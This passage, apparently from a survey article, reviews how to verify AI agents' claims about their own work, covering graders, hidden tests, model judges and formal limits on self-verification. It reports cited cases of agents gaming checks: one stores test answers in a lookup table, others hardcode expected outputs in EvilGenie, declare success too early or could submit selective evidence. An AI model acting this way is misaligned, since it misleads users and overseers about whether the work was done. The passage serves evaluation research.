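| Agent with the requirements and its own check results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, refusing unjustified conclusions only | 0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME, also directing the agent to useful checks | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME, also running the remaining checks itself | 0% | 59.2 |

Giving the agent more information made it state more conclusions, both justified and unjustified. In 67 cases, it reported a conclusion even though its own results had ruled out every route. This shows that putting rules in a prompt doesn't ensure that an agent follows them.

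PRIME's result of zero unjustified conclusions is less informative, because the benchmark guarantees it. The program's routes are also the answer key, and the checks return the same values the key uses. Three other gating systems that Khosravi and Huo adapted for comparison also reported no unjustified conclusions.

Refusal alone lowered the average score from 38.0 to 30.1, because the agent often settled for a weaker conclusion. Directing the agent more than made up for the drop, and running the remaining checks raised the average to the maximum possible on these tasks. But if the developer knows where all the evidence is, a simple script can run the checks without an agent.

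Outside the benchmark's assumptions, errors can enter in two ways. If the program records results faithfully and displays only approved conclusions, then

P(the user sees an unjustified conclusion) ≤ P(the rules are wrong) + P(a recorded result is wrong)

Khosravi and Huo tested the second source of error by having a model judge written evidence in 240 tasks. PRIME reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6 percent of them, compared with 4.2 percent for the agent without the gate. The gate did not help because the program accepted the model's wrong judgments as evidence. When PRIME accepted a judgment only if a second one agreed, its rate fell to 0.8 percent, but it needed more model calls and scored slightly lower.

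One test of the first source of error used rules that a model had written from a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. PRIME reached an unsupported conclusion for 3.2 percent of 600 real registrations, judged against an independent tracker. In a larger set of 1,999 registrations, 55 of the 70 errors involved certificates that extend the reporting deadline. The model had left these certificates out of the rules. The agent without the gate made no such errors on the 600 registrations, but it stopped at weaker conclusions and scored 31.2, compared with 47.7 for PRIME. Following an incomplete rule to the end can therefore produce more mistakes than stopping early.

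### Scoring the search as well as the answer

An agent that claims something doesn't exist has nothing to quote as evidence. If it reports that no other code calculates tax, the only possible evidence is that it searched everywhere such code might be. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks this by scoring the record of what an agent searched and opened, as well as its answer.

The rules come from a contract that sets out which places the agent must search, which records it may use and what cutoff date applies. A program compares the agent's tool calls with the contract and calculates

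S = [wₐ × answer score + wₜ × path score] × (1 − v)²

Here wₐ and wₜ are weights and v is the rate at which the agent broke rules on access or dates. For questions about whether something is missing, the answer has a weight of 0.3 and the path 0.7. A violation rate of 50 percent cuts the total to a quarter.

In one test, Flynt asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro whether anyone had created a certain page in a simulated company's internal wiki. The agent said nobody had and explained its answer fluently, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Two model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the response 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the path 0.273, for a total of 0.191. The score of 0 in the paper's summary is for the answer alone.

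The judges saw only the question and the response, not the agent's searches, so the case doesn't show that a model judge would fail with the full record. The answer was also wrong, and an ordinary answer key would have caught it. The same is true of the paper's other two detailed cases. None of the three cases shows the problem that GroundEval is mainly meant to catch, which is a correct answer that the agent had no valid way of reaching.

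Another of Flynt's results supports this point better. On questions about missing items, the same model's answers averaged 0.487 when it had no tools or documents and 0.359 when it could search. Many of the answers it gave without tools or documents were right even though it had no evidence for them, so an evaluation that scored only correctness would have rewarded it for guessing. The study covered only 96 questions, one model and one simulated company.

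### Writing the rules

All these schemes move work from judging the agent's output to preparing the rules. *NumTrace* (2026) can detect that a financial report uses a real number for the wrong year, but its scoring program needs reference answers that the agent never sees. PRIME needs a complete set of routes, and its results on clinical trials show that one missing exception can do a lot of damage.

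GroundEval reduces this work by drafting the contract from a recorded run of an agent, which brings back some of the circularity. If the agent searches only the checkout folder, the draft won't include the invoice folder, and later runs can pass without opening it. Flynt relies on a human reviewer to notice such gaps and recommends drafting from several representative runs.

Some rules also settle a question that people could reasonably dispute. One of Flynt's questions was whether an HR employee could have known about a design discussion. The contract reduced this to whether her role gave her access to the meeting transcripts, which it did not. But people can also learn about a discussion by attending it or hearing about it from a colleague. A program can apply Flynt's definition consistently, but someone still has to decide whether the definition is right.

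Such rules are hardest to write for open-ended judgments. Flynt excludes style, persuasion and subjective quality from GroundEval. Kadaboina makes a similar distinction in medicine. A program can confirm that a lab value in an agent's report matches the patient's record and that a quoted guideline exists, but these checks can't establish whether the diagnosis is correct.

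## Separating the grader from the agent

When no rule can determine whether an agent's work is good, someone or something has to grade it. The developer can choose how much the grader shares with the agent, and each kind of separation prevents some of the ways a claim can end up supporting itself. The table applies each kind to the tax example.

| What the developer separates | In the tax example | What this cuts | What stays open |
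|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The same model reviews the patch in a new session | The pull of the agent's earlier messages | The model may misread the task in the same way again |
| The model | Another company's model reviews the patch | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes that both models make |
| The agent's account | The reviewer gets the changed code and the test log, but no explanation | Confident wording | Whatever the agent didn't run or record |
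| The tests | The shop's programmers try orders that the agent hasn't seen | Tests that share the agent's misunderstanding | Cases the programmers didn't think of either |
| The source of facts | A program reads the tax on real orders | Anything the agent can write | A badly chosen measurement |

### A new conversation or a new model

Reviewing the output in a fresh context requires one more model call, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that it removes much of the self-attribution bias. But the new reviewer lacks what the agent learned while working. If the developer fills this gap by passing along the agent's notes, the reviewer also receives the agent's guesses.

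A different model may not share the agent's misreading of the task, although Hossain and colleagues found that even leading models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compared the two options directly. The agents had to install a software analysis tool, such as one that searches code for bugs, and run it on an open-source project. They often declared success too early, for example after the tool had printed its version number or processed a toy file.

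Their own agent, AnalysisAgent, needs a model judge's approval before it can finish. The judge runs on the same model but doesn't see the conversation or the agent's reasoning. It receives an evidence package containing summaries of each stage (including which commands worked and which failed), recent output from the analysis, and the locations of the result files. The judge compares the output with an example that a model wrote from the tool's documentation. If the judge doesn't approve, the agent receives the reasons and continues working.

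The table shows one run of each version on 35 tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Judge | Tasks the agent claimed to finish | Claims that a person confirmed | Share confirmed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 24 | 89% | $0.31 |
| Same model, with the evidence package | 34 | 31 | 91% | $0.34 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, with the same package | 31 | 28 | 90% | $0.36 |

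Bouzenia and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the evidence and the separate context, not from using a different model. Their comparison suggests that a developer can get a useful check without paying for a second model. But the two judges differ by only three tasks in a single run, so the comparison doesn't show that the same model is the better judge.

The judge also did little for the reliability of the agent's claims, which was about 90 percent in every version. The number of finished tasks rose, and the number the agent claimed to finish rose from 27 to 34. Rejection alone can't easily explain this, because a judge that can only reject claims should not lead an agent to make more of them. Chance may account for part of the difference.

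Sharing a model also gives a weak agent a weak judge. With GPT-5-nano, AnalysisAgent passed its own judge on 77 percent of tasks, averaged over three runs, but a manual check of one run confirmed success on only 54 percent. With Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 97 and 94 percent.

The package also doesn't exclude all model-written text. AnalysisAgent uses a separate model call to summarise each stage for the next one. If a summary reaches the judge but omits a failed step, the judge's evidence may contain no record of the failure.

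### When the agent selects the proof

An agent can also assemble the evidence itself. *SmartSnap* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, trains phone-operating agents to finish a task and then prove that they did. It doesn't accept the agent's written summary as proof, because the agent has an incentive to leave out failures. Instead, the agent lists the numbers of the steps it wants to submit, and a program copies each action and the phone's response from the record, so the agent can't reword what happened.

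If the record contains no good proof, the agent may take extra steps to produce some. In the paper's example, an agent clicks a button to install a browser extension, and the confirmation box disappears. This doesn't show that the extension loaded, so the agent looks for the extension's icon in the toolbar.

A model judge then reads the task, the agent's final message and the selected steps. The judge must assume that anything missing from the evidence didn't happen. The agent earns a reward for a proven success and a smaller one for relevant evidence, even if that evidence proves failure. The agent loses some reward as the evidence gets longer.

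The paper reports performance gains of up to 26.08 percent for models with 8 billion parameters and 16.66 percent for models with 30 billion. These figures measure how well the agents did their tasks, not how often a misleading selection gets past the judge.

Some circularity remains because the agent chooses which evidence to submit. Suppose the task is to turn off Wi-Fi. An agent turns it off, then accidentally turns it back on while checking another setting. It submits only the earlier screenshot, which is authentic and shows Wi-Fi off. The judge's strict rule doesn't help, because the evidence contains no sign of a later change. Training could make this worse, since the agent is rewarded for convincing the judge and penalized for adding more evidence. To reduce the risk, a program could always add some items that the agent didn't choose, such as the phone's final settings.

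The same problem arises when a tool shows users evidence beside an agent's answer. A user can confirm in seconds that a quoted test result is real, but can't see a later failure that the display omits. A link to the full log would let more careful readers find that failure, and always showing the latest run of every test would help readers who don't follow links.

People can also redo the work instead of reading about it. To confirm AnalysisAgent's successes, a reviewer rebuilt each environment from the files the agent had produced, then compared the results with a reference prepared by hand. The reviewer looked for signs that the tool had analysed the right project, such as warnings that named the project's files. This check doesn't depend on the agent's choice of evidence, but it takes much longer than reading a display, and someone had to prepare 35 references first.

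### Tests the agent has not seen

Once someone has written them, hidden tests take fewer resources than other ways of rerunning the work. *SpecBench* uses them to grade agents that build 30 programs from written specifications. The programs range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents can see tests that check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features that the specification requires to work together. A database might pass separate visible tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, then fail a hidden test that does both in one query.

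Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the task, measured in lines of a reference solution. It never exceeded 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points for some programs over 25,000. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

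In the most striking case, the agent was supposed to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line lookup table. This table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests.

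*SpecBench* calls the gap "reward hacking", but deliberate tricks like this were rare. Most failing programs had features that worked alone but broke in combination. A similar gap appeared in a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built with a different test suite under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of *SpecBench*'s visible tests but only 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, which the suite used to build it had never tested. So a gap can show that the visible tests were incomplete even when nobody tried to exploit them.

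Showing agents more of the combined tests cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on one database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

Hidden tests also take a lot of work to prepare. *SpecBench* has 2,783 of them, and each of its 30 programs needed a reference solution to show that the tests were possible to pass. Like any check, hidden tests become less useful if the agent can resubmit until it passes.

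### Catching cheats by reading the code

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found hidden tests less useful in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the test files, which made cheating easy. They hid up to ten tests per problem. A model judge then read the problem and the final code, but not the agent's account of how it wrote the code, and looked for cheating such as storing the expected answers.

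On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 raised one false alarm as a judge and missed no known cheats. This is a good result, but it is based on very few cases. The researchers compared judges on code from two agents, Codex and Claude Code, which had stored test answers on only four of these problems. Across all 308 solutions, including those to ambiguous problems, they counted 12 cheats, and GPT-5 missed two. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. People mainly reviewed solutions that an automatic check had flagged, so some cheats may have gone undetected.

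Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed the hidden tests. Seven were cheats and three were heuristics, which are shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem, such as returning zero for every large number. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics on the clear problems passed the hidden tests as well, because those tests came from the same incomplete set as the visible ones.

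A judge that looks for cheating does not establish whether the code works. On the clear problems, 21 percent of Codex's solutions and 35 percent of Claude Code's were wrong but involved no cheating. The judge can correctly find no cheating in any of these solutions, but a user who took that verdict to mean the code works would be misled.

### One sign-up page under three graders

Neither method can tell whether people will respond to a change. Park and Choi studied such a task, in which an agent edited a website to increase the number of visitors who signed up. They kept the agent and the task the same and changed only the grader:

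- **The agent's own report:** the grader accepted an edit if the agent changed the files and explained why this would help.
- **A model judge:** a stronger model read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default and to beware of attractive additions that slow the page down.
- **A simulator:** a program calculated how many simulated visitors would sign up and accepted an edit only if the number rose.

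Each run had six rounds. Accepted edits stayed on the site, while rejected edits were undone and the agent received the reason. Park and Choi ran each arrangement three times, so each grader judged 18 edits. The simulator also measured sign-ups in the other two arrangements, but these measurements did not affect the graders' decisions.

The agent could not reach the simulator, which ran on a separate network. Park and Choi confirmed this before every run by placing a secret string on the simulator's network and checking that they couldn't fetch it from the agent's side. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every round and never found it.

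The agent claimed that every edit was an improvement. The counts of edits below follow from the published rates.

| | Agent's own report | Model judge | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted edits that reduced sign-ups | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Improvements rejected, out of 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Highest sign-ups reached, average of three runs | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
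| Sign-ups after the last round, average of three runs | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

All three arrangements started from an average of 33.3 sign-ups and gained from an obvious early improvement. When the agent's own report served as the grader, later edits reduced sign-ups by 19 percent from their best level. In one run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 over three rounds, then fell to 91 as the agent added a customer quotation and other standard marketing elements.

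The judge accepted 5 of the 8 real improvements and 4 of the 10 edits that reduced sign-ups, which gives its approval a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. An approval therefore raised the chance that an edit was an improvement from 44 percent to 56 percent. With only 18 edits, this difference could be due to chance.

The judge's reasons were sensible. It approved a redesigned top section with a list of benefits because the change seemed clean and easy to use, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites for suspected broken links, though they raised sign-ups by 15 and 16. It could measure the text length and page size from the files, but not how strongly each affected visitors.

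Park and Choi then gave the same graders a task whose success they could check in the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge now made no errors, while half the edits accepted on the agent's own report still brought no improvement. So the judge could check carefully when the files contained the answer.

The simulator's perfect record, however, was guaranteed, because it accepted an edit when its own count rose, and Park and Choi used the same count to decide which edits were improvements. They needed an experiment only to find out how often the other graders disagreed with the simulator.

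They also tested whether the simulator helped by giving the agent more information. When the agent learned only whether each edit had passed, without the numbers, final sign-ups averaged 110.0 instead of 113.0. The decision to keep or undo an edit therefore seems to have mattered more than the numbers, although three runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect from the numbers.

Park and Choi describe this small pilot as a preliminary draft. It covers one agent model and one main task with its control, and the three graders judged different sequences of edits. The draft plan defined an error as accepting an edit that changed nothing. No grader made an error on the main task by that definition, so Park and Choi widened it to include accepting harmful edits and reported both versions.

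The synthetic world is a larger limitation. The simulator's visitors respond only to a clear button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. A customer quotation can add text and make the page larger, but it can't make a simulated visitor trust the company. Real visitors might respond differently, and other settings in the simulator would change the error rates. Park and Choi reply that large trials on real websites have also found that most ideas experts consider plausible don't help. Those trials support their point that plausibility is a poor guide, but not the figure of 44 percent.

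### Why the results differ

The judge in *EvilGenie* did well and the one on the sign-up page did badly, but the two results don't conflict. A judge can find a table of stored answers by reading a short program, but the number of visitors who will sign up isn't in the files. A stronger model might know more about how visitors behave in general, but it would still be predicting that number.

*SpecBench* lies in between. In principle, a judge could find every fault in a large program by reading the specification and the code, since together they determine whether the program works. But the judge would have to trace how tens of thousands of lines interact, and running a combined test is much easier. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to struggle more with larger projects, and cite another study in which judges did substantially worse on real software projects than on contest problems.

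Hidden tests added little in *EvilGenie*, partly because they were the same kind of test as the visible ones. In *SpecBench*, they checked something new: whether the features worked together. For the tax fix, withholding three of ten similar checkout orders would catch an agent that had stored the expected answers. Catching an agent that had looked only at the checkout code would require a test of the invoice code.

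### Graders that measure the wrong thing

A grade based on measurements of the outside world doesn't depend on what the agent says, but it can still be wrong if the measurement is poorly chosen. In one round, the agent removed the step in which new users verify their email addresses. The simulator counted this as an improvement because sign-ups rose by 7. The judge had rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts. The experiment recorded that rejection as an error, though the owner of a real website might well agree with it.

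Real measurements also vary by chance, which the simulator's did not. Suppose 3 percent of visitors sign up and an edit raises the true rate to 3.3 percent. If 1,000 people see each version, a grader that accepts any increase in the count will approve the edit only about 63 percent of the time. If the edit instead lowers the rate to 2.7 percent, the grader will still approve it about 32 percent of the time. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 2, not far above the judge's 1.6, even though no model helped decide. With 100,000 visitors to each version, the grader would almost never reject the good edit or approve the bad one, but a small website might need months to get that many.

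A strict rule that every edit must raise the count also has a drawback, because it would reject repairs and tidying that keep the site working without attracting anyone new, as well as changes that help only after a later step. Park and Choi suggest applying such a rule only after results have been flat for some time.

For the sign-up page, a developer could combine the two graders, using a count of verified accounts to decide whether an edit had worked and a model judge to flag changes that no owner would want. The judge would catch some bad edits that raise the count, and a drop in the count would reveal plausible edits that drive visitors away. Both would miss an edit that brought in verified users who never came back, unless someone also measured whether users returned.

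## Where checking has to stop

The most serious objection to the non-circularity principle is that if every grader needs an independent grader before anyone may rely on it, checking never ends and no claim can have support. For example, a website owner who measures whether new users return has to trust that measurement. The counting program may have a bug, and the person who checks the program may overlook it.

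The principle rules out circular support, but not support from a source that nobody has certified. Someone who rejects an agent's report on its own work but accepts a test runner's result still needs a reason for treating them differently.

### What a grader can't tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the regress formally. He describes each evaluator as a partition of its inputs, in which inputs it can't tell apart share a cell. His example uses twenty worked solutions, one for each combination of valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. An evaluator that reads only the final answer has ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution.

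The evaluator sends each solution to an examinee and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that solution. An examinee that misreads 8 as 3 gives the same reply whether it is sent an 8 or a 3, so it fails on one of them. An examinee that reads the answers correctly can pass even if it cannot read the reasoning. A pass therefore shows that the examinee can distinguish everything the evaluator can, but not whether it can distinguish more.

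Checking whether an evaluator's distinctions are fine enough leads to a regress, because it takes a sharper evaluator, whose distinctions need the same check. If there are finitely many inputs, the chain of ever sharper evaluators has an end, but no evaluator in it can establish that it is the sharpest. An evaluator also can't find its own blind spots by looking at inputs one at a time, because it responds identically to two inputs it can't tell apart.

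Mahran's theorems assume that the evaluator tries every input and that the examinee remembers nothing between inputs. Any route from input to reply counts as perception, so a program that just copies its input passes every such test. The results are about telling things apart, not competence. The regress is an informal argument from these theorems.

Limited graders can correct one another without a superior grader above them. Certifying that a grader has no blind spots would take a grader that makes finer distinctions, but exposing one blind spot takes only an observer that separates two things the grader confuses. In the example, the second observer reads only the reasoning and sorts solutions into two groups, valid and flawed, a distinction the grader misses. Together, the two can tell all twenty solutions apart.

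A second source also limits how far an agent can mislead its evaluator. Suppose an agent writes its own report but can't write to the system log, which records whether tests ran but not which orders they covered. An evaluator that compares the two would catch a false claim about whether the tests ran, but not one about which orders they covered.

Even an uncertified check can provide evidence, though doubt about the check makes that evidence weaker. Suppose a working test runner passes 90 percent of right patches and 10 percent of wrong ones, but the user thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is broken and passes everything. The user should then expect 92 percent of right patches and 28 percent of wrong ones to pass. This doubt lowers the likelihood ratio of a pass from 9 to 3.3. If a patch had a 50 percent chance of being right, a pass raises that to 77 percent instead of 90.

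The user's 20 percent estimate also rests on something, perhaps how often similar programs have failed, and nobody has certified all of that. Checking eventually depends on trust that no further check supports, which raises the question of whether a system could supply that trust for itself.

### What a formal system can't prove about itself

A formal system consists of axioms and rules that a program could use to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

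A formal system's proof of its own consistency would not reassure a doubter, because under ordinary logic an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so such a proof would show that the system is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem extends the result to individual statements. Let Prov(A) mean that the system has a proof of A. Then:

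if the system proves "Prov(A) → A", it also proves A

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only for statements A that it already proves. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* derive Gödel's theorem as a special case by taking A to be the false statement 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means that the system is consistent. If the system could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1.

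*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines the problem this causes for an agent that builds a similar agent and needs to trust its reasoning. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives the example of a machine that may take an action only after proving a statement A. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that reasons by the same rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable. To conclude that A is true, it needs "if A is provable, then A is true", which it can prove only if it can prove A. It therefore has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows the proof is valid.

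The machine has the same difficulty with its own proofs. It may be able to show briefly that a proof of A exists, even when the proof is too long to write out.

Weaver shows that it isn't enough to let the machine act whenever it proves that A is provable. The machine may prove that it can prove a property of each whole number separately, yet be unable to prove that all whole numbers have it. Or it may prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half.

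### Weaver's way out

Weaver adds the term "assertible", which means roughly that a statement has a perfect justification. The system may infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". Accepting such a rule would mean assuming that every proof is sound, including proofs that use the rule. The system also can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

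With these restrictions, the system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. The designer then adds a rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". The machine can now act on its assistant's report without rereading the proof.

The phrase "verify their own soundness" overstates the guarantee. Weaver shows that if the original system's axioms are true, the new system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough, since he gives a consistent system with a false axiom whose extension proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. That extension also proves that everything it proves is assertible, so such a proof does not distinguish true starting axioms from false ones. Confidence in the machine has to come from someone's reasons for accepting the original axioms.

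Letting the second agent act on its own judgment is harder. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that the first agent doesn't know which statements the second will prove, so it seems to need advance assurance that any proof the second produces would be reliable. Weaver's simplest remedy is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act.

Weaver also offers a solution for agents that do act. Each agent must prove that its action makes success assertible through a certain number of layers ("it is assertible that it is assertible that…"), and each successor needs one fewer layer than the agent before it. An endless line of successors would use up any ordinary finite number of layers, so Weaver leaves the starting number unspecified. He calls this reasoning nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

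An agent that needs only high probability may avoid the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

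These theorems limit what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. They don't help a user decide whether to believe an agent's report that "212 tests passed", because that report describes an event that left a log. The user can compare many such reports with their logs and estimate how often they are right. The theorems don't rule out a good track record, and a proof that the agent's logic is sound wouldn't establish one.

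### Circular trust in the senses

People also rely on sources they can't check independently. Someone who doubts their eyesight might look at a desk, see a mug and conclude that their eyes are working. *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification* (Sosna, 2021) uses an example like this to introduce epistemic circularity, the use of a source of belief to establish that source's reliability. Checking the mug by touch would still rely on the senses.

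The philosopher William Alston defended some reasoning that uses a source's own outputs to support its reliability. He held that a reliable source can justify beliefs even if nobody has first shown that it is reliable. If perception is reliable, then beliefs such as "there is a mug on the desk" can be justified, and they can serve as premises in an argument that perception is reliable. Unless some reasoning like this is allowed, nobody could justify believing that a basic source is reliable.

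A believer in crystal balls can make the same argument, using the ball's readings as evidence that the ball is reliable. Alston's defenders can reply that the ball is unreliable, so premises based on its readings aren't justified. This reply explains how perception differs from a crystal ball if perception is reliable, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure whether their source is reliable.

Richard Fumerton would ban circular support outright, which leads to scepticism about whether any basic source is reliable. Michael Bergmann tries to avoid that scepticism while still allowing circularity. Sosna argues that both treat circularity too much as a threat. On his view, it is part of how beliefs that don't rest on inference become justified.

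None of this justifies trusting an agent's verdict on its own patch. Alston's defence of perception depends on the lack of an alternative, but a user who doubts a patch can run tests. Perception also differs from the stuck fuel gauge in the bootstrapping example, because someone can reach for a mug they see and find nothing there. Since sight and touch could disagree, their agreement is some evidence. An agent that rereads its own note learns nothing that could contradict it. A user can therefore accept Alston's defence when they rely on their eyesight to read a test log, and still reject the agent's note as evidence.

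### Whether an agent should obey its own doubts

Self-trust can also mean keeping a conclusion despite one's own criticism of it. Believing something while judging that belief unjustified is called epistemic akrasia. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that an agent need not give up every conclusion it judges unjustified, because the process that decides which conclusions to keep may use information that isn't available to the agent's self-assessment.

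In a hypothetical example, an evaluator that is right nine times in ten has issued a warning about each of a thousand conclusions. Sound reasoning produced 100 of them and defective reasoning produced 900. An internal signal, such as the model's confidence, is present in 95 percent of the sound cases and 5 percent of the defective ones. The self-assessment can't use this signal, but it can use a separate clue, such as the result of a fallible check.

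Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point. In Agolli's scores, keeping a defective conclusion loses one point. The table shows these scores and what they would be if the deduction were two points.

| What the agent keeps | Sound conclusions kept | Defective conclusions kept | Score, cost of 1 | Score, cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 100 | 900 | −800 | −1,700 |
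| Conclusions with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Conclusions with the signal that the self-assessment also approves | 38 | 1 | 37 | 36 |

The self-assessment is correct in 920 of the thousand cases, yet giving it a veto lowers the score from 50 to 37. The veto changes the outcome only when the agent would have kept a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. This happens in 101 cases, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them, so a critic with high overall accuracy can still be wrong in most of the cases where its veto changes the outcome.

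Agolli doesn't conclude that the agent should ignore its doubts, which can be a good reason to check a conclusion even where it would be a mistake to withdraw it. Suppose the agent can check a conclusion before reporting it, and each check deducts 0.2 points. Checking the 101 disputed conclusions yields 36.8 points, compared with 13 for reporting them unchecked. Checking the 39 approved ones would lower the score, because only one is defective.

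The arithmetic is right, but the case for overruling the self-assessment holds only if the harm from keeping a defective conclusion is no more than about 1.3 times the benefit of keeping a sound one, as the last column of the table illustrates. A developer who would rather lose a good patch than ship a bad one should probably keep the veto, at least until someone has checked the patch.

The signal must also be nearly 15 times as likely after sound reasoning as after defective reasoning, among the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. Agolli sets this ratio at 19. For comparison, Luo and colleagues found that an agent's own check was only about 2.3 times as likely to pass a right solution as a wrong one.

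There is less direct evidence about internal signals. Agolli cites a 2025 study by Orgad and others, in which a classifier trained on one model's internal states separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85 on one dataset. The model's own assessment scored 0.74, and Agolli's hypothetical signal would score 0.95. The study also measured only whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound. Agolli concedes that no one has shown that a current system fits his description.

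When an agent's conclusions conflict with its self-assessment, it also can't tell from the conflict alone which to trust. Agolli describes two groups of a thousand warned conclusions. In both, the agent keeps 140 and its self-assessment rejects all thousand. In the first group 95 of the 140 are sound, and in the second only 45 are. Deferring to the self-assessment loses 50 points in the first group and gains 50 in the second. A developer can find out which group a particular agent resembles only by comparing the agent's past conclusions with an outside answer key. A habit of overruling one's own doubts also needs such a record to be justified.

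### Evidence an agent can write for itself

An agent can supply the evidence for its own claim if something it did not create checks that evidence. A formal proof is the clearest case. A proof checker such as Lean tests each step against fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how confident they sounded. The user still has to trust the checker, which is much simpler than a language model, and make sure the theorem is the one they wanted proved.

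The checker can be much weaker than the agent. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, tested agents on 100 tasks in which they had to prove a claim to a verifying program. In one kind of task, the agent claims that two networks of points and links differ by more than the labels on their points. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the agent which one it picked.

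If the networks differ, a powerful enough agent can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the agent can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of 23 lucky guesses in a row is about one in 8.4 million, which is the benchmark's upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. The verifier doesn't need to be able to settle the question itself. This partly answers the regress, because a weaker grader can check a stronger agent's claim without certifying anything else about the agent.

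Failing to produce an accepted proof is much less informative than producing one. Every claim in the benchmark was true, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 62 of the 100 tasks on average. In eight of the 40 tasks that required several rounds of questions, it found the right method but failed for other reasons, such as mishandling the protocol. In an agent's informal checks on terminal tasks, by contrast, a failure was more informative than a pass.

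Some answers need no special checker because they are easy to verify once found. An agent may have to search for two factors of 8,051, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) applies this idea to an AI system that has to interpret its own rules. "Be helpful" might mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests, and "be honest" and "protect privacy" also have two readings each. Some combinations of readings conflict, and the number of combinations grows from eight with three terms to more than a billion with thirty.

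Young proves that deciding whether a consistent reading exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But if the agent supplies a consistent reading, a program can quickly confirm that it breaks none of the constraints. He presents the result as a limit on self-verification, but an outside searcher would face the same combinations. In small cases, a system can answer quickly and still have checked completely, contrary to his suggestion, since a computer can try eight readings almost instantly. Even a consistent reading may not be the one the rules' author intended.

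An agent's confidence can't be verified in this way, but users can learn how far to trust it from the agent's track record. If an agent says it is 90 percent sure about each of 200 patches and 140 turn out to be right, the user should treat its next "90 percent" as roughly 70 percent, provided the new patch resembles the old ones. An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still be unhelpful, though. If it says "50 percent" about every patch and is right half the time, its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the good patches.

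Agolli cites mixed findings on language models. In 2022, Kadavath and others found that models could judge with some reliability whether their own answers were true. In 2024, Xiong and others found that the confidence models state in words tends to be too high. In 2026, Wang, Zhou and others found that stated confidence didn't guide models' decisions about whether to answer, even when the penalty for errors made it better to abstain. A developer who wants to use a model's confidence should therefore test how well it matches accuracy on the task in question, and test again when the model or task changes.

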